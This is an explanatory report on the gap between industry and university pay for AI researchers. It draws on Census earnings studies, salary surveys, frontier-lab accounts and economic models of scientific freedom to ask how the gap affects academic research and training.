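# How high industry pay for AI researchers affects academic research and collaboration

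## How universities and companies employ AI researchers

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers work mainly for universities, which employ them to teach, train doctoral students and publish research, and for companies, which employ them to build products and the models behind them. Both recruit from the same small pool, and over the past fifteen years companies' pay at the top of the field has risen far above what universities offer. The pay gap, meaning the difference in yearly earnings between comparable AI researchers in companies and in universities, has led economists, professors and deans to ask whether universities can keep the people on whom open research and teaching depend, and how science will be affected if they cannot.

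In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, sold Google a startup that had grown out of his laboratory and moved there with two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, an economic study of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) describe the sale as an early sign of a wider shift of AI research towards firms with the most computing power, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that large models need. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, companies competed harder for the few people who knew how to build such systems. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have bid most eagerly for them. These labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

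### The academic career

An academic career starts with a doctorate, which usually takes five to six years in the United States. The student does research under a professor and often teaches. Most figures on university jobs in the field come from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, an annual questionnaire to doctorate-granting computing departments in the United States and Canada. It covers all of computing, not just AI. According to *Doctoral Programs*, the survey's section on doctoral students, 61.7% of the 2025 graduates of US departments went to industry and 32.2% to academia. These shares exclude more than a quarter of the graduates, because the departments did not know their next step.

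People who stay in academia often become postdocs, who hold temporary research jobs in an established professor's group. Recent postdocs made up 38% of the assistant professors that departments hired in 2025, compared with 17% who came straight from a doctorate, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*. Assistant professors are on probation for tenure. The standard American account of tenure is the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, agreed between the American Association of University Professors and an association of colleges. It limits probation to seven years, after which a university may dismiss a teacher only for adequate cause or in a genuine financial emergency. It also grants teachers full freedom in research and publication, though research for money needs an understanding with the university.

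Someone who begins a doctorate at 22, spends two years as a postdoc and serves the full probationary period reaches tenure at 36 or 37. Not everyone gets tenure. The National Education Association, a teachers' union, counted 61% of faculty at public research universities and 57% at private ones as tenured or on the tenure track (NEA, 2026). The others work on contracts that may last several years or less than one.

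### How universities set pay

Universities pay researchers from two main sources. Student fees, along with state money at public universities, cover professors' salaries for the nine-month academic year. Grants that professors win from government agencies for specific projects pay for students, equipment and often part of the professors' summer salary. In the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries*, the median nine-month salary in July 2025 was $131,032 for an assistant professor, $203,943 for a full professor and $66,504 for a postdoc. A full professor whose grants covered all three summer months at the same rate would earn about $272,000. The survey pools departmental averages, so a few individually negotiated salaries may be much higher.

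Universities can't easily use grants to match a company's offer, because grants fund a project for a few years and then stop. Grants matter more for the size of a professor's group. The Association of American Universities (AAU) describes each doctoral student as a long financial commitment, and argues that without predictable federal funding a university cannot know how many students it can support to the end of a degree. A professor considering a company's offer therefore also has to consider whether there will be students to work with at the university.

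Universities pay more in some fields than in others. Full professors of computing earn somewhat more than the average for all subjects, which is $172,101 for men and $150,245 for women, according to the AAUP's *The Annual Report on the Economic Status of the Profession, 2025-26* (2026). The median for a full professor of computing is $230,000 in private departments and $201,000 in public ones. But ten times the average professor's salary would be at least $1.5 million. Presidents of private doctoral universities, the best-paid group of presidents in the AAUP's survey, earn a median of $850,000. Deans would struggle to justify a $1.5 million salary to the historians and chemists whose teaching helps to pay for it.

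Universities also have little room in their budgets. After inflation, the average full-time salary in American higher education was 9.5% lower in fall 2025 than in fall 2019, and only 40.6% of institutions with comparable figures raised salaries faster than prices that year. Tenure makes the problem harder because a university that grants a large salary during a boom keeps paying it for decades after the boom ends.

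In economics, a worker's *outside option* is the best job she could take instead of her current one. If Meta offers a professor a job at $2 million a year, that job is her outside option even if she turns it down. Company pay can therefore affect universities even when nobody resigns, because a professor who stays can ask for a lighter teaching load, more laboratory space or permission to work part of the week for a company. Akcigit and colleagues argue that rising outside options strain university budgets, which rely on teaching income and grants to fund research.

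### What a company buys, and how it pays

A company that hires a researcher pays for their future work and gains the right to publish the findings, patent them or keep them secret. It also gains what the researcher already knows, including unpublished knowledge such as which approaches failed. Sometimes a company acquires a whole team, as Google did with Hinton and his students. The same researcher can be worth far more to a company than to a university because the company can apply their ideas on a larger scale. An idea that cuts computing costs by one percent saves $100 million a year for a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, but almost nothing for a university laboratory with a few dozen chips.

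Companies also gain standing by hiring well-known academics, whose research carries more weight than an unknown employee's. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors within a few months to produce research for decision-makers in government and business.

Much of the pay comes as company shares. Drawing on Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts the average cost at $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*, a Chinese-language report on the same filing, the company had 5,300 employees, and share-based pay made up $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion, or roughly two thirds. These figures cover all staff, not only researchers, and include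 payroll taxes. The share expense is an accounting value, not cash that employees received.

Employees usually receive their shares in instalments over several years, which is why newspapers often quote a compensation package (salary, bonus and shares together) as one large total. The value of the shares rises and falls with the company's. Staff at a private company can't sell their shares on a public market, but some companies arrange tender offers, in which investors or the company itself buy shares from employees. In June, Wilson (2026) reported in *AI liquidity* that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out US$14 billion.

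Paying in shares lets a company offer high pay before it makes a profit. In 2023 Anthropic's staff cost more than twice its revenue. In the first nine months of 2026 they cost about 15% of revenue, though the company still reported a net loss of $104 billion for the period. Universities have no shares to offer, so even a very good year does not make their professors rich. Shares also make pay harder to measure. The US Census earnings records that Akcigit and colleagues use include shares once the employee owns them outright and options once the employee exercises them. They leave out unexercised options and any later rise in the share price, so they probably understate what companies pay the best-paid researchers.

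### What universities supply

Companies also publish research, some of it very important, but they decide case by case what to publish. Academic freedom lets professors make that decision themselves, and their careers depend on publishing work that others can check and reuse, a practice known as open science. Hiring professors does not give a company a published literature that all its rivals also contribute to and read.

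Universities also train nearly all the AI researchers whom companies later recruit. Departments that have answered the Taulbee Survey every year since 2020 awarded a record 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, 50% more than five years earlier. Companies that hire these graduates do not reimburse the universities for the years of supervision.

A *spillover* is a benefit of someone's work that goes to people who did not pay for it, as when a startup builds on a method from a published Berkeley paper. Much of the worry about pay rests on this idea. Wages reflect the value an employer can capture, not the full value of the work to everybody, so higher pay at companies doesn't necessarily mean researchers do more good there. A professor whose papers help many strangers may be paid less than the work is worth, and the market may draw too many researchers away from work whose benefits employers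 can't capture. How large the spillovers are, and whether researchers produce fewer of them inside companies, are empirical questions.

A tenured professor can publish unwelcome findings about a company's model without the company's permission. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, argues that as the labs draw professors and students away, society risks losing the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. Tiku reports that industry observers also worry corporate backing can distort how researchers approach their work. Joint appointments, in which a person holds a university post and a company post at once, have blurred the line between company insiders and outsiders.

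### Telling cause from coincidence

Researchers who join companies differ from those who stay in universities, so simply comparing the two groups is misleading. This problem is called *selection*. For example, if companies mostly recruit professors who have already turned from theory towards products, those professors might have published less in the following years even if they had stayed.

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compares researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar researchers whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Because the two groups started out alike and something close to luck separated them, the difference partly reflects what companies look for, not only which researchers were better to begin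 with.

Another answer is the *event study*, which tracks outcomes in the years before and after a change and compares them with those of a group that did not go through it. A researcher might, for example, compare the number of papers a professor published in each of the three years before and after a move to Google with the number published by a similar professor who never joined a company. Akcigit and colleagues make a stricter comparison, between academics who moved to industry and academics who moved from one university to another, so that everyone in the study has changed jobs. They remove each person's fixed level of output and any effects shared by people of the same age and field in the same year. This leaves the gap between the two groups in each year, relative to the gap in the year before the move.

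The study finds little sign that the groups were already drifting apart before the move, which supports attributing the later gap to the new job. However, it cannot rule out that a person changed research plans and employer at the same time. The estimates also rest on moves between 2004 and 2018, before ChatGPT and the pay that followed it. In these data, "industry" means every employer outside higher education, including hospitals as well as Google.

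### The argument about pay

People who worry about company pay usually make a chain of claims, and often make them in one breath. 张, in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by the news site The Information, quotes two professors at Berkeley in 2026. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist, said that departures had risen sharply and that the knock-on effects were worse than most people realised. Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing, warned that losing people to companies with closed models would weaken Western open-source AI. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

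1. The pay gap between companies and universities is large.
2. Pay moves researchers out of universities who would otherwise have stayed.
3. Researchers who move share less of their work.
4. The students and colleagues who stay behind lose teachers and research partners.
5. Science as a whole is worse off.

Each premise could be wrong on its own. The pay gap could be enormous for a few hundred top researchers and modest for everyone else. Even a large gap might not be why people leave. According to the same Chinese report, computing power is the constant driver of departures, and Gonzalez said it would be hard to give up industry's resources and return to graduate students with very little equipment. Researchers who move might keep publishing, or might have stopped anyway. A department that loses a professor might soon hire another, as departments did in 78% of their searches for assistant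 professors in 2025. And even if the people who leave publish less and are hard to replace, science could still benefit overall if they achieve much more with a company's computers and enough of that work becomes public.

In an older assessment, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, accepted that American computing departments probably have too few teachers for the students who want to learn AI. It doubted that companies were the main cause, because the number of new PhDs entering academia each year had stayed roughly constant while student numbers soared, and universities had not created enough posts. More recent figures only partly support this explanation. Industry took just 7.5% of the faculty whom computing departments lost in 2025, far fewer than retirement or other universities did. Yet when departments failed to fill a post,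 the most common reason, at 46%, was that candidates had turned the offer down. The survey does not record where those candidates went. If most of them went to companies, high pay may be drawing people away before they become professors, which counts of departing faculty would miss.

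## How large the pay gap is

The size of the pay gap depends on who counts as a researcher and what counts as pay. Between 2011 and 2021, an ordinary AI researcher in American industry earned roughly one and a half times as much as one in a university. By 2021, researchers at the top of the field earned about five times as much in industry. Base salaries leave out company shares, which make up most of the pay at some frontier labs. Studies of people who publish leave out company engineers who have never written a paper, while surveys of everyone with a computing doctorate mix AI specialists with people who do quite different work. The large totals reported in newspapers are sometimes for offers that the person refused.

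### How the Census study measures pay

Akcigit and colleagues needed to know both what each person researches and what they earn, and no single source holds both. For research they used Microsoft Academic Graph, an open database of scholarly papers. For earnings they used Census Bureau payroll records, which draw on the wage reports that employers file with state unemployment insurance offices and cover more than 95% of private-sector jobs. Papers carry no social security numbers, so the economists had to work out which J. Chen on a paper was which J. Chen on a payroll:

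1. They took the authors' names and institutions from each paper and located each institution.
2. They searched the Census Bureau's person records for people of that name within 50 miles of the institution. This often produced several candidates, partly because 16% of authors in the database have only an initial for a first or last name.
3. They matched the institution to an employer in the Bureau's business register, by tax number where possible and otherwise by name and place.
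4. They kept the candidate who was on that employer's payroll within two years of the paper's publication.

The procedure identified 63% of author-paper pairs and at least one author on 81% of papers. It tends to miss people who live far from the institution listed on their papers, as academics with several affiliations often do.

An author counts as an AI researcher if the field they have published in most often is artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, pattern recognition, natural language processing, mathematical optimisation or data science. One paper is enough to be included, and people stay in the data if they stop publishing, as many do after joining a company. The data cover 42,000 people and their earnings from 2001 to 2021. A computer vision specialist who now works for a hedge fund counts as an industry AI researcher, but a Google engineer who has never published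 is not included.

The economists measure pay using each person's best-paid job. They include only quarters when the person also worked for that employer in the quarters before and after, so that a job started in mid-March does not look badly paid. They multiply average quarterly earnings by four and convert the result to 2015 dollars.

In this study, "top 1%" earnings are the earnings at the threshold of the top 1%, so everyone above the threshold earns more. Census confidentiality rules forbid publishing one person's pay, so the figure is the average for the 11 people closest to the threshold. "Mean" earnings are an average of the logarithms of earnings, converted back into dollars. If three people earn $100,000, $100,000 and $1 million, their ordinary average is $400,000, but this method gives about $215,000. A few very large salaries affect the study's mean less than they would an ordinary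 average, so it is closer to what a typical person earns.

### Pay at the top

The table gives the thresholds that Akcigit and colleagues report for AI researchers and for scientists in all fields, in 2015 dollars.

| Threshold | Industry, 2001 | Industry, 2021 | Academia, 2001 | Academia, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, top 1% | $595,000 | $1,940,000 | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| AI, top 10% | $236,300 | $517,300 | $183,500 | $185,700 |
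| All sciences, top 1% | $835,100 | $1,254,000 | $398,900 | $528,600 |
| All sciences, top 10% | $271,700 | $415,200 | $190,800 | $221,300 |

In AI, the pay threshold for the top 1% more than tripled in industry and rose by 30% in universities. The sharp rise in industry began in the early 2010s, around the time the image recognition system AlexNet won a major contest by a wide margin in 2012.

According to the study, the top gap grew by 400% in AI and 75% across all sciences from 2001 to 2021. In AI, it grew from $0.30 million ($0.60 million minus $0.30 million) to $1.51 million ($1.9 million minus $0.39 million), making it about five times as large. Across all sciences, it grew from $0.44 million ($0.84 million minus $0.40 million) to $0.77 million ($1.3 million minus $0.53 million), making it 1.75 times as large.

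The study rounds top industry pay across the sciences from $1.254 million up to $1.3 million, which slightly understates the contrast with AI. Based on the figures in the table, the pay gap grew by about 66% across all sciences and 427% in AI. Part of this contrast comes from AI's smaller starting gap. Dividing industry pay by academic pay avoids this problem. In AI, the top industry threshold rose from 2.0 to 4.9 times the academic one, compared with a rise from 2.1 to 2.4 times across the sciences.

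Few people earn above these thresholds. Around 2020 the data contained about 22,500 AI researchers in industry and 12,000 in academia, so the top 1% was at most about 225 people in industry and 120 in academia. The gap is smaller at the top 10% threshold, where industry pay rose from 1.3 to 2.8 times academic pay because the academic threshold hardly changed in twenty years.

The study's abstract compares top industry scientists with "comparable academics", but the two groups differ in age. Among the best-paid 10% of AI researchers, the median age in the latest years was 41 in industry and 54 in universities. Professors usually reach the highest university salaries late in their careers, so comparing people of the same age would probably show an even larger gap.

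### Pay in the middle

For ordinary researchers, the study reports mean pay for men and women separately, averaged over 2001–2010 and 2011–2021. Between the two periods, men's mean pay rose from $120,000 to $158,000 in industry and fell from $99,000 to $93,000 in universities. Women's mean pay rose from $88,000 to $113,000 in industry and fell from $79,000 to $77,000 in universities. In the second period, mean pay in industry was 1.7 times that in universities for men and 1.5 times for women.

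Mean pay for AI researchers in universities rose from $73,000 in 2001 to $87,000 in 2021, but prices rose by about half, so pay fell by 22% in real terms. The mean for scientists of all fields in the same data fell by only 0.8%, close to the 0.7% fall in official statistics on faculty salaries. Akcigit and colleagues attribute the larger fall in AI mainly to a change in who was in the data, so professors did not necessarily take a 22% pay cut. As the field grew, it took in more doctoral students and adjuncts (teachers on part-time or short contracts). These people earn less, and payroll records capture some student stipends poorly.

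A mean of $87,000 is also low for professors. In 2025 the median salary for newly hired assistant professors was $128,000 for nine months, according to the Computing Research Association. Some of the measured gap between ordinary researchers in industry and academia therefore comes from comparing employees with students.

The event study avoids this problem by following people from one job to the next. After adjusting for earlier differences in pay, people who moved to industry earned more than academics who changed universities, by 34% in the year of the move and 63% three years later. For scientists in all fields, the three-year gap was 23%.

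Two years before moving, people who went to industry earned about 37% less than people who went to another university. Many of those going to industry were probably in junior posts, so the 63% is a better guide to the raise a young researcher can expect than to what a company would offer a full professor.

### What the earnings records leave out

Payroll records leave out unexercised options, later gains on shares, and the proceeds when a researcher sells a startup, so the industry figures are too low. But an employee who exercises several years' worth of options at once can look like a top earner for that year, so some of the pay at the very top may belong to earlier years.

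Consulting income is missing too, because companies report payments to contractors on a different tax form. A professor who advises a company for a fee appears to earn only a university salary and any other wages from a payroll job, so the gap looks wider than it is for professors who consult.

The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. No data with the same coverage exist for later years, so the evidence on recent pay comes from company accounts, surveys of new graduates and press reports.

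### Company accounts and press reports

Company accounts are the firmest evidence on pay at the frontier labs, because they cover everyone on the payroll. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 at a total cost of £258 million, or about £2.3 million each. *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Guardian's coverage, reports that £87 million of this was salary and £168 million was company shares. The average per person a year earlier was £1.1 million.

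Even without shares, that is almost £800,000 a person. The average for researchers is probably higher, since they receive the most and the staff also include salespeople and government affairs specialists. But with only 110 people, a few awards can change the average substantially. One share award of £50 million would make up a fifth of the total. Anthropic's figures cover a much larger staff. The monthly cost in its prospectus comes to about $1.3 million per employee a year, nearly five times what a median full professor of computing earns with a full summer of grant pay.

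The largest pay figures come from press reports on Meta, which began recruiting for a new "superintelligence" laboratory in the summer of 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had recently co-founded a startup. Meta offered him about $125 million over four years, according to The Star's *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article. Deitke turned it down. After he met Zuckerberg, Meta raised the offer to as much as $250 million over four years, and he accepted, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta*.

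That would be $62.5 million a year, more than twenty times the Census threshold for the top 1%, even after adjusting for inflation. Fortune (2025) reported packages of up to $300 million over four years for other researchers. These figures come from people familiar with the negotiations, and the $300 million is a maximum, so some packages may be much smaller.

Andrew Tulloch's case shows how far the reported value of an offer can be from actual earnings. In 2025 Meta offered him a package that newspapers valued at $1.5 billion. According to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, it would have been worth that much only if he received the highest bonuses and Meta's shares performed extremely well. Tulloch refused, but joined Meta a few months later on terms that neither side disclosed. In September 2026 he announced that he was leaving.

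The companies also dispute some of the numbers. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that Meta was making very large offers, and reports put its signing bonuses at up to $100 million. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay, according to the Chinese essay *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026).

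Part of a widely reported pay package may also only replace what a researcher gives up by changing jobs. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* notes that Meta's offers included compensation for shares that researchers forfeited by leaving another company. For example, someone who gives up $40 million of OpenAI shares for a $100 million package gains $60 million. A professor has no such shares to lose. Many of the most famous offers were bids for another company's staff, so they are weak evidence of what companies pay to hire from universities.

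### Pay in China and Israel

High pay extends beyond California. An essay by 宁明亮Seerning repeats figures from one Chinese headhunter that circulated in press reports in 2026. The headhunter said that ordinary candidates with new doctorates from well-known universities earn 2 to 3 million yuan a year, and the very best earn 8 to 9 million, or more than $1 million. The companies have not confirmed these figures, and the essay uses them only as a guide to scale.

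ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) also relies on recruiters' accounts, as reported by the Chinese outlet Tech Planet. They say specialists with three to five years' experience in training models at ByteDance, DeepSeek or Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot, routinely receive 10 million yuan or more a year in cash and shares. An outside offer of less than 20 million yuan, about $2.8 million, no longer attracts a senior DeepSeek researcher. Recruiters have an interest in high expectations because their business depends on people changing jobs, so their figures are best read as what some candidates can ask for.

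In Israel, companies offer sought-after researchers 50,000 to 90,000 shekels a month plus options, according to industry sources in Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026). The same article cites a recruitment agency's average of about 46,800 shekels for generative AI developers in the first half of 2025. The researchers' salaries thus range from only slightly above that average to just under twice as much.

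None of these reports gives university salaries, so they don't show how large the pay gap is in either country. They do suggest that a professor in Beijing or Tel Aviv can get a large raise without moving abroad.

### What new doctorates earn

*Expected Median Salaries for Doctorate Recipients Are Highest in the Industry Sector*, from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, reports results from an annual government survey of people finishing doctorates. In 2024, new computer science doctorate recipients with a definite job in the United States expected a median salary of $180,000 in industry, $100,000 in academia and $70,000 as a postdoc. "Industry" here includes government and nonprofit employers. The figures cover basic annual salary and exclude shares and signing bonuses.

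In 2022, median salaries were $160,000 in companies and $97,500 in academia, according to NCSES. The 2022 company figure excludes government and nonprofits, which paid less, so company salaries may have risen faster than a comparison with 2024 suggests. In 2024, the gap in base salary for a typical graduate was a little under two to one, much smaller than the multiples in newspaper headlines.

VnExpress' *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* reports on a survey of 150 organisations that the National Association of Colleges and Employers ran in the autumn after Meta's hiring spree. The organisations projected an average starting salary of $121,667 for computer science doctorates in 2026, down 4.2% on the year before. The sample is small, and the projections cover all of computer science, so pay in AI could rise even if the average falls.

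### Extreme offers and the typical researcher

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who each earn $500,000, and it replaces one of them with someone on Deitke's reported $62.5 million a year. Mean pay rises by 12%, to $562,000, but the median and the threshold for the top 1% stay at $500,000. A handful of extreme packages therefore cannot explain the fivefold gap in the Census data, which reflects high pay for a couple of hundred people. Likewise, one can infer very little about the other 999 researchers' pay from the one extreme package.

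Pay for people with computing doctorates as a whole is much lower than the 2025 offers. In 2023, the median salary of U.S. residents with a doctorate in computer and information sciences and a full-time job was $185,000, according to NCSES's *Median annual salary of U.S. residing full-time employed doctoral scientists and engineers*. That figure combines salaries from universities, companies and government, and predates the 2025 offers.

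宁明亮Seerning argues that pay at the top can rise sharply without raising everyone else's because a company bidding for a star considers how much it would lose if a rival hired that person. A failed training run can waste tens of millions of yuan, so paying a few million to someone who can prevent one looks cheap. The extra pay therefore goes to people with whichever skill is scarcest at the moment, and their premium would shrink if a different skill became the bottleneck.

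The Chinese recruiters also describe top pay packages rising while fewer people could get them. According to ChinaTechNews, companies that used to make offers to middling candidates now focus almost entirely on graduates of top universities who went straight to a leading lab and have already completed a project there.

Universities also compete for people whose industry pay would be well above the median. Larry Birnbaum, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, says in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) that PhDs working in corporate research can earn up to five times a professor's salary, which averages $155,000. Five times that average would be about $775,000, more than four times the official median for new PhDs in industry. Birnbaum was trying to recruit a student whom Google had invited to its headquarters to meet its co-founder Sergey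 Brin and chief executive Sundar Pichai.

Henry Hoffman, who chairs computer science at the University of Chicago, described a star student with no professional experience who left the doctoral programme for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance. Both accounts concern exceptional students, and neither professor gave a figure for the average graduate. But a department with one post to fill usually wants an exceptional student, so it competes with offers closer to Birnbaum's $775,000 than to the national median of $180,000.

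## Pay, computing power and freedom to publish as reasons to leave

When a new PhD turns down a university post for a frontier lab that pays four times as much, the higher salary may not be the reason. The lab also gives her thousands of chips and a team of engineers, though it may take away her right to decide what she publishes. Pay explains her choice only if she would have taken the university post had both jobs paid the same, with everything else about them unchanged. Nobody can observe that directly, so the closest evidence comes from economists' studies of how much salary scientists will give up for the freedom to choose and publish their own research.

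### What freedom is worth to a scientist

If researchers enjoy choosing their own topics and publishing their results, universities can hire them for less than companies can. Part of the pay gap then compensates researchers for lost freedom, and a professor who moves for a 25% raise may be no better off. Economists call this a *compensating wage difference*: the extra pay a worker demands for a job with worse conditions, or the pay they give up for one with better conditions. Similarly, hospitals usually pay nurses more for night shifts.

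The salary that scientists give up for the freedom to publish is hard to measure because the best scientists tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom. Suppose every scientist will accept 20% less for a job that allows publishing. An average scientist is offered $80,000 for a job without publishing and $64,000 for one with it. An excellent scientist is offered $120,000 and $96,000. If the average scientist takes the job without publishing and the excellent one takes the job with it, a comparison of their salaries will show that the publishing job pays $16,000 more.

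Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this mistake by comparing several job offers that the same postdoctoral biologist received before accepting one. A person's ability is the same in all her offers, so any difference between them must come from the jobs. Offers with more scientific freedom paid less, even when Stern left out the academic offers, so companies too can hire scientists for less by letting them do more science. The result depended critically on comparing offers made to the same person, as the example above suggests.

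*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) puts the pay difference between jobs with and without scientific freedom at roughly 20 to 30% of salary. Aghion and his colleagues suspect that this understates how much scientists value freedom, because Stern's method only covers people willing to consider both kinds of job. If half of all scientists would join a company for 25% more pay and the other half would not join for any salary, the offers would show a difference of 25%, and the second half would not appear in the data.

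Stern's figure comes from biologists more than twenty years ago, so it is only a rough guide to AI. In the Census results, scientists of all fields who moved to industry earned a 23% premium, about what Stern's biologists would have wanted for their lost freedom. For AI researchers the premium was 63%. Someone who needed 25% more to give up her freedom and received 63% more would come out about 30% ahead. Lost freedom explains even less of the pay gap at the top of the field. A 30% premium on the academic top-1% threshold of $392,000 is about $118,000, or 8% of the difference between that threshold and the one in industry.

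*Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) studied more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for jobs. Some would refuse to give up publishing at virtually any price, but more than a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay. For this group, a company's higher salary does not have to make up for losing the freedom to publish.

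Candidates who cared more about recognition from their peers and about contributing to society wanted more extra pay to give up publishing, while those who cared more about money wanted less. Candidates who thought highly of their own ability, and those at top institutions, also wanted more, but they cost companies more to hire even when the job allowed publishing. A frontier lab therefore can't expect to hire a star cheaply by letting her publish, though it may have to pay her even more if it doesn't.

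These preferences were stated by people who had not yet taken a job, and a student who says she would never give up publishing may feel differently when offered a contract. The candidates also weighed publishing against pay, and computing power was not part of the choice. Interest in pay and interest in computing power may go together. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that PhD students who preferred industry cared more than would-be academics about both salary and access to resources. If the same people want both, looking at who goes to industry won't show which of the two attracted them.

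Companies now ask researchers to give up more freedom than they once did. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind has introduced six-month embargoes and stricter internal review of papers, and that Meta has made drastic cuts to its research unit FAIR. Some of the rise in pay could be compensation for these restrictions, but most of it can't be, because top pay began rising in the early 2010s, when the companies still published freely.

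### When a project should move to a company

Aghion and colleagues use the same idea to ask which research belongs in universities and which in companies. Their model leaves out spillovers, the usual argument for universities. A company can buy an idea at any stage and keep it secret, but universities still have a role because their scientists cost less.

An idea has to pass through several stages before it becomes a product worth V dollars. At each stage a scientist can take a practical approach, which advances the idea with probability p, or an alternative approach, which doesn't advance it but may interest her more. She learns which one she prefers only after studying the idea. The probability that she prefers the practical approach is α.

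A university pays a researcher R, which is what she could earn in another profession, and lets her choose her approach. She chooses the practical approach with probability α, so the idea advances with probability αp. A company tells her to take the practical approach, so the idea advances with probability p. If she would rather do something else, which has probability 1 − α, following the order is as bad for her as losing z dollars. Before joining, she therefore asks for R + (1 − α)z, where the extra (1 − α)z is a compensating wage difference.

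At the last stage, the expected payoff from employing one scientist is:

- in a company: pV − R − (1 − α)z
- in a university: αpV − R

The company's payoff minus the university's is (1 − α)(pV − z). The project should therefore move to a company when pV, the expected value of success, is greater than z, the value a scientist places on having a choice. The same rule applies to earlier stages, with V replaced by the value of reaching the next stage.

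Suppose a scientist costs a university $100,000 a year, would choose the practical approach 80% of the time, and would need an extra $500,000 to do work she didn't want. A company has to pay her $200,000, because there is a one-in-five chance that it will give her such work.

| Expected value of the practical approach (pV) | Payoff in a university | Payoff in a company |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
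| $500,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $800,000 |

The company pays $100,000 more to make sure she does the practical work in the one case in five when she wouldn't have chosen it. The extra pay is worthwhile only if a fifth of the expected value is more than $100,000.

Early ideas have a low expected value because so much can still go wrong. Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug that would be worth $10 billion after ten successful stages. If the chance of getting through the last nine is one in a thousand, success at the first is worth about $10 million, so saving on salaries matters a great deal. At the last stage, salaries hardly matter compared with $10 billion, and it is more important that every scientist works on the drug. The economists prove that a project should never go from a company back to a university, and that it should move to a company earlier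 if the product is worth more or if scientists mind losing control less.

A project can also move from a university to a company too early. In one numerical example with eight stages, the best plan keeps the first three in universities, and the product succeeds 7.8% of the time. If a company buys the idea as soon as it can make any profit from it, only the first stage takes place in a university, and the success rate drops to 4.4%. Because company scientists are expensive, the company hires about two for the second stage, which gives that stage a 20% chance of success, compared with 50% in a university. The example exaggerates the difference by assuming that academic scientists cost nothing, so a university can hire as many as it likes.

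Companies may also drop promising basic work. Suppose an idea could lead to an applied project two stages from the market and a basic project five stages away. The basic project might be more valuable at university salaries but lose money at company salaries. A company that owned the idea would then put all its scientists on the applied project. If the idea stayed public, some academics would probably work on each.

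A company might try to avoid paying the extra salary by promising scientists freedom. In the model, scientists can't rely on this promise, because the company gains by directing them once they have joined. Aghion and colleagues think universities can keep the promise because they are nonprofits, whose administrators have little to gain from close supervision. Researchers who relied on a company's early openness would have had reason to fear changes like the cuts at FAIR and the embargoes at DeepMind.

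The model does not include computing power. In it, a scientist who takes the practical approach is equally likely to succeed at a university or a company, which is unrealistic for research that needs thousands of chips. In the example above, universities do better on projects with an expected value between $125,000, where they break even, and $500,000. If a company's chips doubled the chance of success and cost $100,000 per scientist, universities would do better only between $125,000 and about $167,000. If those chips cost nothing extra, universities would not do better on any worthwhile project. The model's case for doing early research in universities is therefore much weaker in fields where researchers need equipment that universities don't have.

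The model also deals with where projects should go, and it predicts little about which people will leave. Scientists in it don't gain by joining a company, because the higher salary only makes up for the freedom they can expect to lose. High pay draws scientists away from universities only when it more than makes up for that loss.

### A rule for choosing between two jobs

One can model a researcher's choice by giving each job a total, which is its yearly pay plus what she would be willing to pay each year for the computing power and data it provides and for the freedom it allows. She moves if the company's total is higher. The table applies this rule to two invented researchers, a theorist who needs few chips and an engineer who studies how to train large models. All figures are in thousands of dollars a year.

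| | Theorist, university | Theorist, company | Engineer, university | Engineer, company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 200 | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Computing power and data | 10 | 50 | 20 | 450 |
| Freedom | 200 | 50 | 300 | 50 |
| Total | 410 | 500 | 520 | 900 |

Both leave. If the university matched the company's pay but bought no chips, the theorist's total there would rise to 610, so she would stay. The engineer's would rise to 720, well below 900, so he would still leave.

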